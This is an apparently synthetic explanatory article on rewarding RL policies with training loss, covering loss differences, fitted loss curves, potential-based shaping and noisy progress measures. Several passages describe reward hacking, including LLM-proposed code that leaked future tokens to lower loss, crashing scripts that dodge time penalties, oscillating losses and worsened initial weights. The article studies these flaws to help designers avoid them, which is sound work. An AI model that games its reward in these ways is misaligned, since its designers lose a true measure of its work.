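# Rewarding a policy with estimated training loss: how loss differences and fitted loss curves mislead or get gamed

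## What does it mean to reward a policy with training loss?

Training a neural network involves many decisions, such as which data to show it, how much to correct it after each batch of examples, when to stop, and how to write the training code. People usually make these decisions from experience and trial and error. Researchers have also built machine-learning systems that learn to make them by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that received higher rewards. The reward often comes from the loss, or prediction error, of the network being trained. That network is the student model, and the system making choices about its training is the policy. The student's training is an inner learning process that runs within the policy's outer one.

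### The student and the policy

A student model has a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its loss measures how badly it predicts with its current parameters, so lower is better. A language model predicts the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and its loss is usually the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that came next. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, sets a target loss of 3.28, which is about what a model would score by guessing evenly among 27 tokens that include the correct one.

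Most students learn by gradient descent. At each step a program computes the gradient ∇L, the direction in which a small change of the parameters w would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

w_(t+1) = w_t − a · ∇L(w_t)

The factor a is the learning rate. A rate that is too low wastes steps, and one that is too high makes the parameters overshoot, so the loss fluctuates or grows. Training loss is the loss on the data the student trains on. Validation loss is the loss on data held back from training, which shows whether the student has learned anything beyond its own examples. A loss curve plots either loss against training steps.

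Xu, Qin and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Learning Rate Control*, built a compact example of a policy that acts on this process. The information that reaches the policy is the state. In their system it is a single number, the student's average loss on the current batch. The policy's output is the action, here the learning rate for the next step. The student takes that step, and the drop in its loss is the reward. The policy's target is the return, which adds up all the rewards still to come and multiplies each later one by the discount factor γ, a number no greater than 1, once per step of delay:

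G = r_1 + γ·r_2 + γ²·r_3 + …

With γ = 1, a drop in loss counts the same whenever it comes. With a smaller γ, early drops count for more.

Each episode for the policy is often a full training run of the student, so training the policy may take a great many student runs. In *A Generalizable Approach to Learning Optimizers*, Almeida, Winter and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained a controller that adjusts the learning rate and several other settings. It acted between 2 and 128 times in each student run, and training it took up to 244,000 such runs.

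Policies differ mainly in what they control. A teacher chooses the task from which the student's next batch of examples comes, as in *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (Graves, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017). A learning-rate controller, like the one Xu and colleagues built, sets the size of each gradient step. A language-model agent rewrites the training code. In *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026), a four-billion-parameter model proposes a change to a NanoGPT script, a second model writes the code, and eight graphics processors (GPUs) run it.

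### Three rewards from one loss curve

Let L_0 be the student's loss before training, L_t its loss after the policy's t-th action, and L_T its loss at the end of the run. The plainest reward arrives once, at the end:

R = −L_T

The loss is negated because reinforcement learning maximises reward and the designer wants a low loss. Working systems use variants of this reward. The controller in *Learning an Adaptive Learning Rate Schedule* (2019) learns from the student's validation loss. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, trained a language model to propose improvements to NanoGPT training and used 1/L as the reward. Tian and Yang give a reward of 10 − L, add 5 points and a further bonus if the student's loss falls below 3.28, and then subtract a penalty for the script's running time. Before that penalty, a final loss of 3.29 receives 6.71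 and a final loss of 3.27 receives 12.73. Nearly all of the difference comes from the bonuses.

A loss-difference reward arrives after every action and equals the earlier loss minus the later one:

r_t = L_(t−1) − L_t

The difference is positive when the loss fell and negative when it rose. Xu and colleagues use this form. Graves and colleagues divide a similar difference by the time needed to process the batch, because they care about the speed of learning. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (Jha, Gupta and Nandi, 2025) trains a policy to pick clusters of training data one after another. The paper bases each reward on the change in validation loss from adding a cluster, using a logarithm to enlarge small changes.

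A fitted-curve reward uses a number that nobody has measured. A program fits a formula to the losses so far, reads off a prediction L̂_T of the final loss, and rewards the policy with

R̂ = −L̂_T

Suppose a run gives the losses 4.0, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.8. In the final-loss example, the run ends at 2.8. In the fitted-curve example, the designer stops a longer planned run at 2.8, and the fitted formula predicts a final loss of 2.7, a value invented for this example.

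| Measured loss | Final-loss reward | Loss-difference reward | Fitted-curve reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (before training) | – | – | – |
| 3.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2.8 | −2.8 | 0.1 | −2.7 |

The loss differences add up to 1.2, the whole fall from 4.0 to 2.8. With γ = 0.9, the return is 0.8 + 0.27 + 0.081 = 1.151, because discounting gives later drops less weight. Each reward shapes the policy through how it ranks one run against another, so it doesn't matter that 1.2 is larger than −2.8. The fitted-curve reward can also credit the policy for improvement that never happens. If the run had continued and ended at 2.75, that undeserved credit would have been 0.05.

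Few published systems reward a policy with estimated training loss. Almeida and colleagues come closest, but they measure the final loss rather than predict it. For each training problem, they first run a baseline from the same initial weights and fit a power law (a curve that falls more and more slowly) to its losses. They use the fitted curve to score the final validation loss of the policy's run. The baseline's worst loss scores 0 and its best scores 1. A loss below the baseline's best scores more than 1, by an amount that depends on how hard further progress should be according to the curve. The reward for the best runs, which the designers most want to encourage, therefore depends on extrapolating the curve.

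Other studies predict the outcome of an unfinished run with trained predictors instead of a fitted formula. Baker, Gupta and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerating Neural Architecture Search using Performance Prediction*, estimated a network's final accuracy from its design and the first quarter of its learning curve, and used the estimates in a reinforcement-learning search for network designs. Rawal and Miikkulainen (2018), in *From Nodes to Networks*, trained one network to forecast how well others would predict text after 40 passes through the data, given their results from the first ten. The forecasts were off by about 3%, and they guided an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the best candidates and involves no policy in the sense used here. Both studies show that early results are quite informative about later ones, but neither tests what happens when a policy with control over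 the training learns to manipulate the prediction.

### Why designers do not simply wait for the final loss

One reason is that training a model for every reward takes a lot of compute. Baker and colleagues cite two earlier searches that used reinforcement learning to design networks. One used 100 GPU-days on 2,700 networks, and the other used 10,000 GPU-days on 12,800. In the NanoGPT experiment by Si and colleagues, the policy proposed 128 ideas per round of learning, and each idea needed eight GPUs for up to 25 minutes. Running them all at once takes 1,024 GPUs and, if every run lasts the full time, about 427 GPU-hours before the policy can learn from the round. At that rate, the experiment's 68 rounds would have taken about 29,000 GPU-hours. The same procedure is not feasible for a large language model, where one training run takes weeks. Almeida and colleagues used just under 512 GPU-days,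 but only because their students were tiny and trained for less than three minutes on average.

Designers can reduce this computation by stopping the run early and predicting the rest, which is the reason to use a fitted-curve reward. Rawal and Miikkulainen report that this cut computation fourfold. Designers can also measure progress on something that takes less computation than the real target. Jha and colleagues want good training data for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they compute the reward with a related 600-million-parameter model on a sample of the data. Graves and colleagues use loss-difference rewards as surrogates because measuring how one training batch affects the final objective usually takes too much computation and is sometimes impossible.

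The other reason to reward every action is that it points the policy more directly to the action responsible. If a controller changes the learning rate 100 times and then receives a single number, each choice gets credit or blame for the whole run, whether or not it was a good choice. These errors average out only over many runs. In the example above, the policy would learn from the figures 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 that most of the improvement came with its first action.

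Lewandowski, Muslimani and colleagues (2022) tested the value of such guidance in *Reinforcement Teaching*. Their policy first received a reward of −1 for every step until the student reached a set level of performance, which encourages speed but doesn't show which steps help. They then added the change in the student's performance at each step, a form of potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged under certain conditions. With the added term, the area under the student's learning curve, where larger is better, rose from 20.3 to 26.5 in a maze-like grid world and from 16.5 to 34.6 in a simulated robot-arm task. The students were themselves reinforcement learners, and their performance was measured by their score on the task, so the result supports frequent feedback in general but provides little evidence about loss in particular.

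The problem is worse for agents that write code, because a script that crashes produces no loss value. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025), a separate language model inserts print statements into the agent's code, and the agent earns partial credit for each stage the script completes, such as loading the data or building the model. Almeida and colleagues likewise keep the final score as the objective, with γ = 1, and add rewards from intermediate validation losses to help the policy learn.

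### Where the reward and the goal come apart

A designer who uses any of these rewards wants a good model but rewards the policy for a number computed from training loss. That number can fail to reflect the model's quality in three separate ways.

Graves and colleagues distinguish the true, or expected, loss on a task, which is the average over every example the task could produce, from the loss on the sample at hand. A program can only measure the second. The two differ by chance, and they can also differ systematically. A student that has just trained on a batch will usually do better on that batch, even if it has become worse on the rest of the task, so a loss difference measured there overstates what the student learned. To avoid this, Graves and colleagues measure the difference on a fresh sample from the same task.

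Present loss can also be a poor guide to final loss. Xu and colleagues describe two controllers, one that lowers the loss quickly and then gets stuck, and one that starts more slowly but ends much lower. The second is better, but an early comparison would favor the first. Rawal and Miikkulainen found this pattern in real curves, where a standard network component learned faster at first than two alternatives found by automated searches but settled at a worse result than either.

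The last gap is between a low loss and a model that is good in the intended sense, and it remains even when the loss is final and exactly measured. Si and colleagues encountered it while building their NanoGPT system. Several times, language models proposed changes to the attention mechanism that leaked future tokens to the student. Attention is the part of a model that lets each token draw on others. A student with access to the next token predicts it easily and achieves a very low loss, but it is useless for writing text, because the next token does not exist yet when the student has to generate it.

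The data-selection experiment by Jha and colleagues may show the same gap in a less obvious form. They rewarded policies based on the small model's validation loss, then judged the chosen data by the larger model's accuracy on test questions. On a hate-speech dataset, randomly chosen data gave 72.6% accuracy. Five of the six reinforcement-learning policies scored lower, between 50.5% and 70.9%, while the sixth reached 88%. It is unclear from these results whether the reward misled those five policies or whether they failed to maximise it.

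A proxy reward is a measurable reward that stands in for the designer's real goal. Si and colleagues call their 1/L a proxy reward because the contest's actual goal is to reach a loss of 3.28 in the shortest time. All the rewards in this section, including the final loss, are proxies, but they leave different gaps. Waiting for the end of the run removes the gap between present and final loss but not the other two.

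A proxy can also improve without progress towards the goal. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, the average reward rose from 0.194 to 0.246, but the best idea of each round showed no clear improvement. Failed ideas earned 0, and the policy drifted towards two simple changes that reliably ran. These made up 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 in the last.

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal, or that harm it. The leaked tokens are an observed example of a change that would have done this. Tian and Yang found another possible example by examining their reward formula before training. Their agent's reward is its score minus a penalty for each second the script runs. A script that crashes on its first line scores zero but incurs almost no time penalty, so it would beat any working script whose score was lower than its time penalty.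 They therefore give every failed script the penalty for the full time limit and subtract a further ten points.

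## When does rewarding each drop in loss amount to rewarding the final loss?

A loss-difference reward arrives after every action, although the designer usually cares only about the loss at the end of the run. In the simplest case the two come to the same thing. With γ = 1, the rewards of a whole run add up to

(L_0 − L_1) + (L_1 − L_2) + … + (L_(T−1) − L_T) = L_0 − L_T

Each intermediate loss appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to L_0 − L_T. The policy has no influence over L_0, so it maximises the sum exactly when it minimises L_T. A run whose loss falls steadily from 4.0 to 2.8 earns a total reward of 1.2, and so does a run whose loss starts at 4.0, climbs to 6.0 and ends at 2.8.

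The intermediate losses cancel only if the loss that ends one step equals the loss that starts the next, so both must be measured on the same data. When the teacher built by Graves and colleagues switches tasks, the last loss on the old task does not match the first loss on the new one, and the sum no longer telescopes. For the total reward to depend only on the final loss, the policy must also be unable to change the starting loss. An agent that writes the training code, including the code that sets the student's initial weights, could start from worse weights and get more reward for reaching the same final loss.

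### What discounting changes

With γ below 1 the cancellation is incomplete. The loss L_t enters the return with weight −γ^(t−1) as the end of step t and with weight +γ^t as the start of step t+1. The two weights add up to −(1−γ)γ^(t−1), and collecting all the terms gives

G = L_0 − (1−γ)·Σ γ^(t−1)·L_t − γ^(T−1)·L_T

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T−1. For the run 4.0, 3.2, 2.9, 2.8 and γ = 0.9, this is 4.0 − 0.581 − 2.268 = 1.151, the same figure as adding up the discounted drops.

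The weights on L_1 to L_T sum to 1, so a policy rewarded with discounted loss differences minimises a weighted average of these losses. Among the intermediate losses, earlier ones get more weight. At γ = 0.99, the final loss gets 37% of the weight in a run of 100 actions but only about 0.004% in a run of 1,000, where the reward barely depends on how the run ends.

Two made-up runs show the effect. Run A's loss drops fast and ends at 2.8, while run B's drops slowly at first and ends at 2.7. The last column uses a modified reward, L_(t−1) − γ·L_t, where γ is the discount factor.

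| Run | Losses | Sum of drops, γ = 1 | Sum of drops, γ = 0.9 | Sum of L_(t−1) − γ·L_t, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 3.0, 2.9, 2.8 | 1.200 | 1.171 | 1.959 |
| B | 4.0, 3.7, 3.3, 2.7 | 1.300 | 1.146 | 2.032 |

Discounting the plain drops reverses the ranking. The modified reward restores it because its discounted sum is L_0 − γ^T·L_T, which doesn't depend on the intermediate losses. This works only if all runs have the same length. If the policy can prolong a run, it can gain reward without lowering the loss. At γ = 0.9, for example, a step that leaves the loss at 2.8 gets a reward of 2.8 − 0.9 × 2.8 = 0.28.

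### The shaping theorem

The modified reward is an instance of potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards a designer can add to a reinforcement-learning problem without changing its best policies. Their answer is any reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and the potential Φ is any fixed function that gives each state a number. Every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the reverse holds too. They also proved that the form is necessary, in the sense that any other added reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the problem.

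The proof is short. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits the return into the next reward R and everything after it:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ·max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, and add and subtract γ·Φ(s′) inside the brackets:

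Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ·max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The optimal values of the shaped problem are therefore the original optimal values minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the ranking of the actions doesn't change. Klassen (2016) adds, in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the same identity holds for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Without discounting, the theorem requires that every policy eventually reaches a final state with no further rewards, and that this state has potential zero.

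If shaping doesn't change the best policy, it can only help a learner find that policy faster. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q estimates include the potential. A good potential therefore gives the learner a head start. The ideal potential is each state's true optimal value, which leaves the learner almost nothing to learn.

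For a student model, the natural potential is Φ = −L, since lower loss is better. The shaping reward is then L_(t−1) − γ·L_t, as in the last column of the table. The state must include the student's parameters, because the loss depends on them. The policy may observe much less than the full state, but this does not affect the cancellation, which happens within each run.

The plain loss difference equals the shaping reward minus (1−γ)·L_t. A designer who discounts plain differences therefore adds a small penalty at every step, proportional to the current loss, and the policy can reduce that penalty by lowering the loss early.

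### Whole reward or added reward

Designers use loss differences either as the whole reward or as an aid added to another reward. If the loss difference is the whole reward, the final loss L_T must remain in the total reward, because it is the only term that connects the reward to the goal. If the loss difference is an aid, every term that depends on the policy must cancel, including L_T.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, showed what goes wrong in the second case. Adding up the shaping rewards over a run of N steps gives

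shaped return = original return + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0)

The policy cannot change the starting potential Φ(s_0), but its actions help determine the state s_N in which the run stops. In Grześ's counterexample, one action leads to a final state with reward 0 and potential 1,000, and another leads to a final state with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first action is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the policy prefers the first, despite its lower reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

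Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where a run stops, whether that is a true end state or just where the program runs out of time. The same state can keep its usual potential in a run that passes through it and continues. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping reward on the last step, but this does not solve the problem, because the potential of the state just before the end then affects the total in the same way.

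With Φ = −L, the rule gives an odd-looking reward on the last step. Suppose γ = 1 and the losses in a run are 4.0, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.8. The first two steps give rewards of 0.8 and 0.3. On the last step the new potential counts as zero, so the reward is 0 − (−2.9) = 2.9, and the total is 4.0. Any other run from the same start also totals 4.0, whatever its final loss. That is right for a reward added to another one that defines the goal, but it would be useless as the whole reward, since every policy would score the same. So the telescoping sum, not the shaping theorem, justifies using loss differences as the whole reward, and it requires keeping the last potential instead of setting it to zero.

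### Checking a published claim of invariance

In *Reinforcement Teaching*, Lewandowski and colleagues give their policy, the teacher, a reward of −1 per step until the student reaches a threshold. They add a reward for "learning progress", m(θ′) − m(θ), where m is the student's performance and θ and θ′ are its parameters before and after the step. They call this potential-based shaping with Φ = m and conclude that it "does not change the optimal policy". Strictly, this conclusion does not follow from the shaping theorem, because the final potential is not zero and the formula omits the discount factor γ.

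Suppose first that γ = 1. A run that reaches the threshold after N steps then has the return

−N + m_N − m_0

In one of their supervised experiments, m is the student's accuracy on validation data and the threshold is 0.95. The final accuracy m_N can exceed the threshold by at most 0.05, while each extra step lowers the total reward by 1, so a slower run can't make up for an extra step by overshooting. The added term therefore affects only the ranking of runs of equal length, or of policies whose average lengths differ by less than 0.05 steps.

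In general, with a penalty c per step and a weight β on learning progress, an overshoot of δ offsets the penalty for βδ/c steps. If the penalty were 0.001 per step instead of 1, an overshoot of 0.05 would offset 50 steps, and the teacher could earn more reward by delaying the finish to end higher.

The effect can be larger for runs that never reach the threshold. The program stops them after 200 or 400 steps, depending on the experiment, and their final accuracy could be anything below the threshold. Under the original reward, all runs that fail at 200 steps score −200. With learning progress, a failed run that ends at 0.9 scores 0.4 more than one from the same start that ends at 0.5. But the final term can differ by at most 1 between two runs, so on average it can outweigh at most one step.

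The settings listed for the supervised experiments give the teacher a discount factor of 0.99, so the missing γ matters too. As with losses, discounted learning progress adds up to a weighted average of the student's performance over the whole run, minus m_0, and discounting shrinks the penalty for late steps. Suppose one student stays at 0.5 accuracy from its first step and jumps to 0.95 at step 150, while a second stays at 0.9 from its first step and reaches 0.95 at step 151. The original reward is higher for the first student by 0.99^150 ≈ 0.22. Learning progress is higher for the second by about 0.31, so the combined reward is higher for the student that takes a step longer. That advantage would not make up for a two-step delay, which would lower the original reward by 0.44.

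The invariance claim is therefore wrong as stated, but the distortion is small when accuracy is the performance measure and each step carries a penalty of 1. Using γ·m(θ′) − m(θ) and setting the final potential to zero would remove the distortion.

Their experiments cannot settle the point because they compare how well the trained teachers perform, not which policy is best in principle. In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the gains from learning progress were measured over ten random seeds, and the results without it were imprecise, with margins of error of ±5.2 in the grid world and ±9.1 for the robot arm. The experiments also tested a variant of the time-to-threshold reward, taken from an earlier teaching system. It gave 23.6 ± 4.8 in the grid world and 14.2 ± 6.3 for the robot arm, and its difference from learning progress was statistically significant only for the robot arm.

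In the supervised experiments, a small network learned to identify the largest of ten random numbers. The teacher could double, halve or keep the learning rate of Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. Lewandowski and colleagues compared rewards on a harder version of the task, with the time limit cut to 200 steps. Rewarding learning progress was critical there for finding a good policy quickly. A teacher trained on a broader set of synthetic tasks also beat Adam's best constant learning rate on two standard image datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but not on a third, CIFAR-10.

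When runs fail under the shortened time limit, the original reward does not distinguish between them, while learning progress ranks them by final accuracy, which it can do only because the last potential is not zero. Part of the benefit may therefore come from this nonzero term, which breaks the invariance, and the rest from better credit for individual steps, but the study did not test this.

### Changes that break the cancellation

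A designer may be tempted to pay for progress and ignore setbacks. The reward for each step is then the drop in loss if there was one, and zero otherwise. Over a whole run this adds up to

(L_0 − L_T) + (sum of all the rises in loss)

so the policy earns more the more often the loss goes up, provided it comes down again. A policy that moves the loss back and forth between 2.0 and 2.5 earns 0.5 per cycle. After ten cycles it has earned 5.0 with no improvement at all, while an honest fall from 4.0 to 2.8 earns 1.2. A learning-rate controller could do this by alternately raising and lowering the rate.

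This example is hypothetical, but the same flaw appeared in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), where Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning rewards while it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest of each circle. (*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has the agent circling the goal, but the original passage, which Klassen quotes, puts the circles around the start.) Ng and colleagues trace several such "bugs" in reward shaping to rewards that are not differences of a potential.

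Klassen reduces the problem to a few positions in a row, where the agent loses 1 point for each move and gains an extra 3 for moving towards the goal. Moving forward and then back earns it 2 − 1 = 1 point, and without discounting it can repeat this forever and earn more than the 100 points at the goal. If it also loses an extra 3 for moving away, as it does with a potential, moving forward and back loses 2 points.

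Clipping causes a similar problem even when it treats rises and falls alike. Lewandowski and colleagues suggest limiting the learning-progress term to between −1 and 1 when the student's score has no known range. If loss differences clipped this way were the whole reward, a policy could let the loss jump by 3.0 in one step, for a reward of −1, and then bring it back down in three steps of 1.0, for a reward of 3. It would gain 2 in total without lowering the loss. The suggestion also includes a penalty of 1 per step, which prevents such gains because no step's reward can then exceed zero.

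Some designers go further and keep only the sign of the change. Five drops of 0.01 and one rise of 0.5 then score 5 − 1 = +4, although the loss has gone up by 0.45. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) uses a reward of this kind. Its policy adjusts the student's loss function during training so that lowering the loss also improves the measure the designers care about, such as classification error. After each adjustment, the student trains for a set number of iterations. The policy then receives +1 if a running sum of the validation error, weighted towards recent iterations, went down, and −1 if it went up, "regardless of magnitude".

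Huang and colleagues report considerable gains over fixed loss functions and no sign that the policy gamed the reward. The +4 example is less of a danger in their setup because each episode lasts a single adjustment. The policy never adds up rewards over a longer run, so it has no incentive to cause a rise now in order to get several drops later. They chose such short episodes because one student run supplies many of them, and they found little benefit in longer ones, though short horizons have problems of their own. The reward still doesn't depend on how much the error changes. An adjustment with a 90% chance of lowering the error slightly and a 10% chance of raising it a great deal has an expected reward of +0.8, while one with an 80% chance of a large improvement and a 20% chance of a tiny setback has an expected reward of only +0.6.

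Lewandowski and colleagues also outline a ±1 reward, added to their penalty of 1 per step, and acknowledge that it is not a potential. Combining the two removes the incentive to be fast, which they do not discuss. An improving step receives −1 + 1 = 0 and any other step receives −2, so a student that improves at every step scores 0 whether it needs 5 steps or 100. Their condition for an improvement is γm(θ′) > m(θ), which at γ = 0.99 also counts some real progress as failure. For example, a rise in accuracy from 0.900 to 0.905 receives −2.

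These changes break the cancellation because they alter the difference itself. Transforming the loss or accuracy before the subtraction preserves the cancellation, since each intermediate value still appears once with each sign. A logarithm can therefore make late, hard-won improvements count for more. With the potential −log(1 − m), raising accuracy m from 0.50 to 0.75 earns 0.69, the same as raising it from 0.90 to 0.95, because both halve the error. Lewandowski and colleagues propose this potential but print it without the minus sign, which would penalise improvement. If such a difference is the whole reward and outcomes vary by chance, the policy maximises the average of the transformed final value, which can rank two risky policies differently from average accuracy.

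If the teacher's reward at each step is the student's new performance rather than the change in it, no terms cancel, and the best policy maximises something like the area under the student's learning curve, according to the same paper.

### Two progress rewards from October 2026

Two recent systems treat the final potential in opposite ways. Both reward an agent for progress on a task, which corresponds to negative loss, though neither trains a student model.

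*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan et al., 2026) keeps the shaping form for robot learning. A vision-language model estimates the robot's progress p from camera images, on a scale from 0 to 1. The robot's policy receives the task reward plus γ·p_(t+1) − p_t, and final states have potential zero. The progress model stays frozen while the policy learns, so the potential is fixed, as the theorem requires. With the same amount of training, the method raised average success across 40 simulated tasks by 18.2 percentage points over the task reward alone. After 30 minutes of training on real robots, it reached 60% success on three insertion tasks, 36.7 points above the task reward alone, and 90% on three tasks of moving objects, 23.3 points above.

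Much of the paper deals with errors in p. Many progress models learn from successful demonstrations, with elapsed time as the measure of progress, so they may indicate progress when a robot has just dropped a cup. By the theorem, even a badly wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but a robot that receives credit for dropping the cup may take much longer to find that policy. Nie and colleagues reduce such errors by also training the model on real failures, with labels that mark where progress stalled, reversed or recovered.

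Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, give up invariance on purpose. They train language-model agents on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a damaged database, and a program scores the agent's files after every turn with a potential Φ between 0 and 1. The agent's reward for a whole attempt is

R = (1 if it passes the final check, otherwise 0) + 0.25·Φ(s_T)

The second term is the sum of undiscounted changes in Φ. Because Φ starts at zero, this sum telescopes to the final potential, which they deliberately leave in place.

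Their reason is that the training method has the agent attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores are zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. With eight attempts, this happens 66% of the time if each has a 5% chance of success, and 92% of the time if each has a 1% chance. If the final potential counted as zero, all the failed attempts would again get the same total. In a test on one type of task, all 192 attempts scored zero on the final check, but the final potentials differed within each of the 24 groups.

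This reward changes the objective, and Hu and colleagues work out how far it can mislead the agent. A successful attempt earns 1.25 and a failed one at most 0.25, so no single failure outscores a success, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy passes 10% of the time and its failures reach Φ = 0.8, while another passes 20% of the time and its failures reach only 0.1. The first has an average reward of 0.305 and the second 0.270, so training would favor the first, which succeeds half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen only when the two success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. That limit is loose for agents that start with a success rate of around 10% or lower.

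The measured results show no sign of such a reversal, but they come from few tasks. On an 18-task evaluation, a nine-billion-parameter model trained with this reward solved two tasks (11%) in at least one of five attempts, while the same model trained only on the final check solved one (6%). Their mean partial scores were 0.29 and 0.25, respectively. Another version received the level Φ(s_t) after each turn instead of the change. Its mean partial score was also 0.29, but it solved only one task, and more of its attempts ran out of space before the agent submitted any work.

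## Can a measured drop in loss be noise rather than learning?

A measured loss depends partly on which examples the program happens to use, though the sums in the last section treated every loss as exact. Even if the student learned nothing between two measurements, the measured loss would fall about half the time, and the policy would be rewarded for a drop that was due to chance.

Measurement errors do little harm over a whole run if γ = 1 and each measurement serves as the end of one step and the start of the next. The intermediate losses and their errors then cancel, leaving only the errors in L_0 and L_T. But the errors still distort the rewards for individual steps, which are the reason for using loss differences. Teachers that choose training tasks are especially vulnerable because they often rate a task by the progress just measured on it.

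### From rewarding error to rewarding progress

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that acts in an environment and a world model that learns to predict what the environment will do next. An earlier version of the system rewarded the controller whenever the model predicted wrongly. The controller was supposed to seek out situations the model had not mastered and move on as the predictions improved. This fails if parts of the environment are random, because the model never learns to predict them reliably and the controller can keep returning to them for reward.

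Schmidhuber's remedy was to reward the controller for improvement in the model's predictions rather than for their error. A second module learns how large the model's error tends to be in each situation, and the controller's reward is the change in that estimate. The controller then gets no reward for trivial data, where the error stays low, and none on average for pure noise, where the error stays high. For example, a student predicting fair coin flips can't get its average loss below ln 2, or about 0.693 per flip, however long it trains. In a test world with 100 states and partly random responses, the model's error on the predictable responses fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

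*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) presented a similar mechanism for robots, called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It steers a robot towards the situations where the robot makes the most learning progress. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues), which tests the mechanism on a real robot, describes these situations as "neither too predictable nor too unpredictable".

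The argument that noise earns no reward holds for average errors, but a teacher has to work with individual measurements. These can favor noise through random scatter or through a systematic bias that depends on which data the program uses to measure progress.

### The bandit teacher

Graves and colleagues treat the choice of task as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who repeatedly picks one of N slot machines and sees only that machine's payout. In each round the teacher picks a task, the student trains on one batch from it, and the measured progress becomes the teacher's reward. The teacher keeps a weight w_i for each task and picks task i with probability

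π(i) = (1 − ε) · e^(w_i) / Σ_j e^(w_j) + ε/N

With ε = 0.05, the teacher picks a task uniformly at random 5% of the time, so every task can still be picked. After each round it adds η·r/π(i) to the chosen task's weight, where r is the reward, π(i) is the probability of picking task i, and η = 0.001. Dividing by π(i) compensates for the less frequent updates to rarely picked tasks. The algorithm, Exp3.S, also blends the tasks' weights slightly, so a task that was useless early can recover once the student can learn from it.

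Two further choices limit the noise. The whole batch comes from a single task, and the program rescales rewards so that the 20th percentile of past rewards becomes −1 and the 80th becomes 1. It then clips rewards to that range so that one extreme measurement can't dominate.

Let x be the training batch, θ the student's parameters before training on it, and θ′ the parameters afterwards. The main measures of progress all have the form L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) and differ only in the batch x′ used to measure the loss.

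| Measure | Batch x′ |
|---|---|
| Prediction gain | The training batch x itself |
| Self prediction gain | A fresh batch from the same task |
| Target prediction gain | A fresh batch from the task the designer ultimately cares about |
| Mean prediction gain | A fresh batch from a task picked at random |

When there is a single target task, target prediction gain is closest to the designer's goal. But it is very noisy, and early in training the student may be unable to improve on a difficult target. Prediction gain is less noisy and needs no extra batch, but it is biased.

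### Why prediction gain favors noisy tasks

Write g(x) for the gradient of the loss on batch x. A gradient step with learning rate α changes the parameters by −α·g(x). If the step is small, the loss on any batch x′ falls by approximately

L(x′, θ) − L(x′, θ′) ≈ α · g(x′)·g(x)

For self prediction gain, x and x′ are independent samples from the same task, so the average of this product is the squared length of the average gradient:

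ν = α · ‖E[g]‖²

This is the true expected progress on the task. For prediction gain, x′ and x are the same batch, so the average is α·E‖g‖². The average of a squared length equals the squared length of the average plus the variance, which gives

E[prediction gain] = ν + α·V, where V = E‖g − E[g]‖²

(Graves and colleagues print the last term without α, although their own definitions require it.) When two tasks have the same true progress, a teacher that maximises prediction gain therefore favours the one whose gradients vary more from batch to batch.

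A made-up example with two coins shows how extreme this can be. The student has one parameter z per coin and predicts heads with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For a single flip, the gradient of its loss is p − 1 after heads and p after tails. The first coin is fair, and the student already predicts 0.5, so there is nothing left to learn. The second lands heads 90% of the time, but the student predicts only 0.7.

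| | Fair coin | 90% coin |
|---|---|---|
| True progress, ν | 0 | 0.04α |
| Variance term, α·V | 0.25α | 0.09α |
| Average prediction gain | 0.25α | 0.13α |
| Average self prediction gain | 0 | 0.04α |

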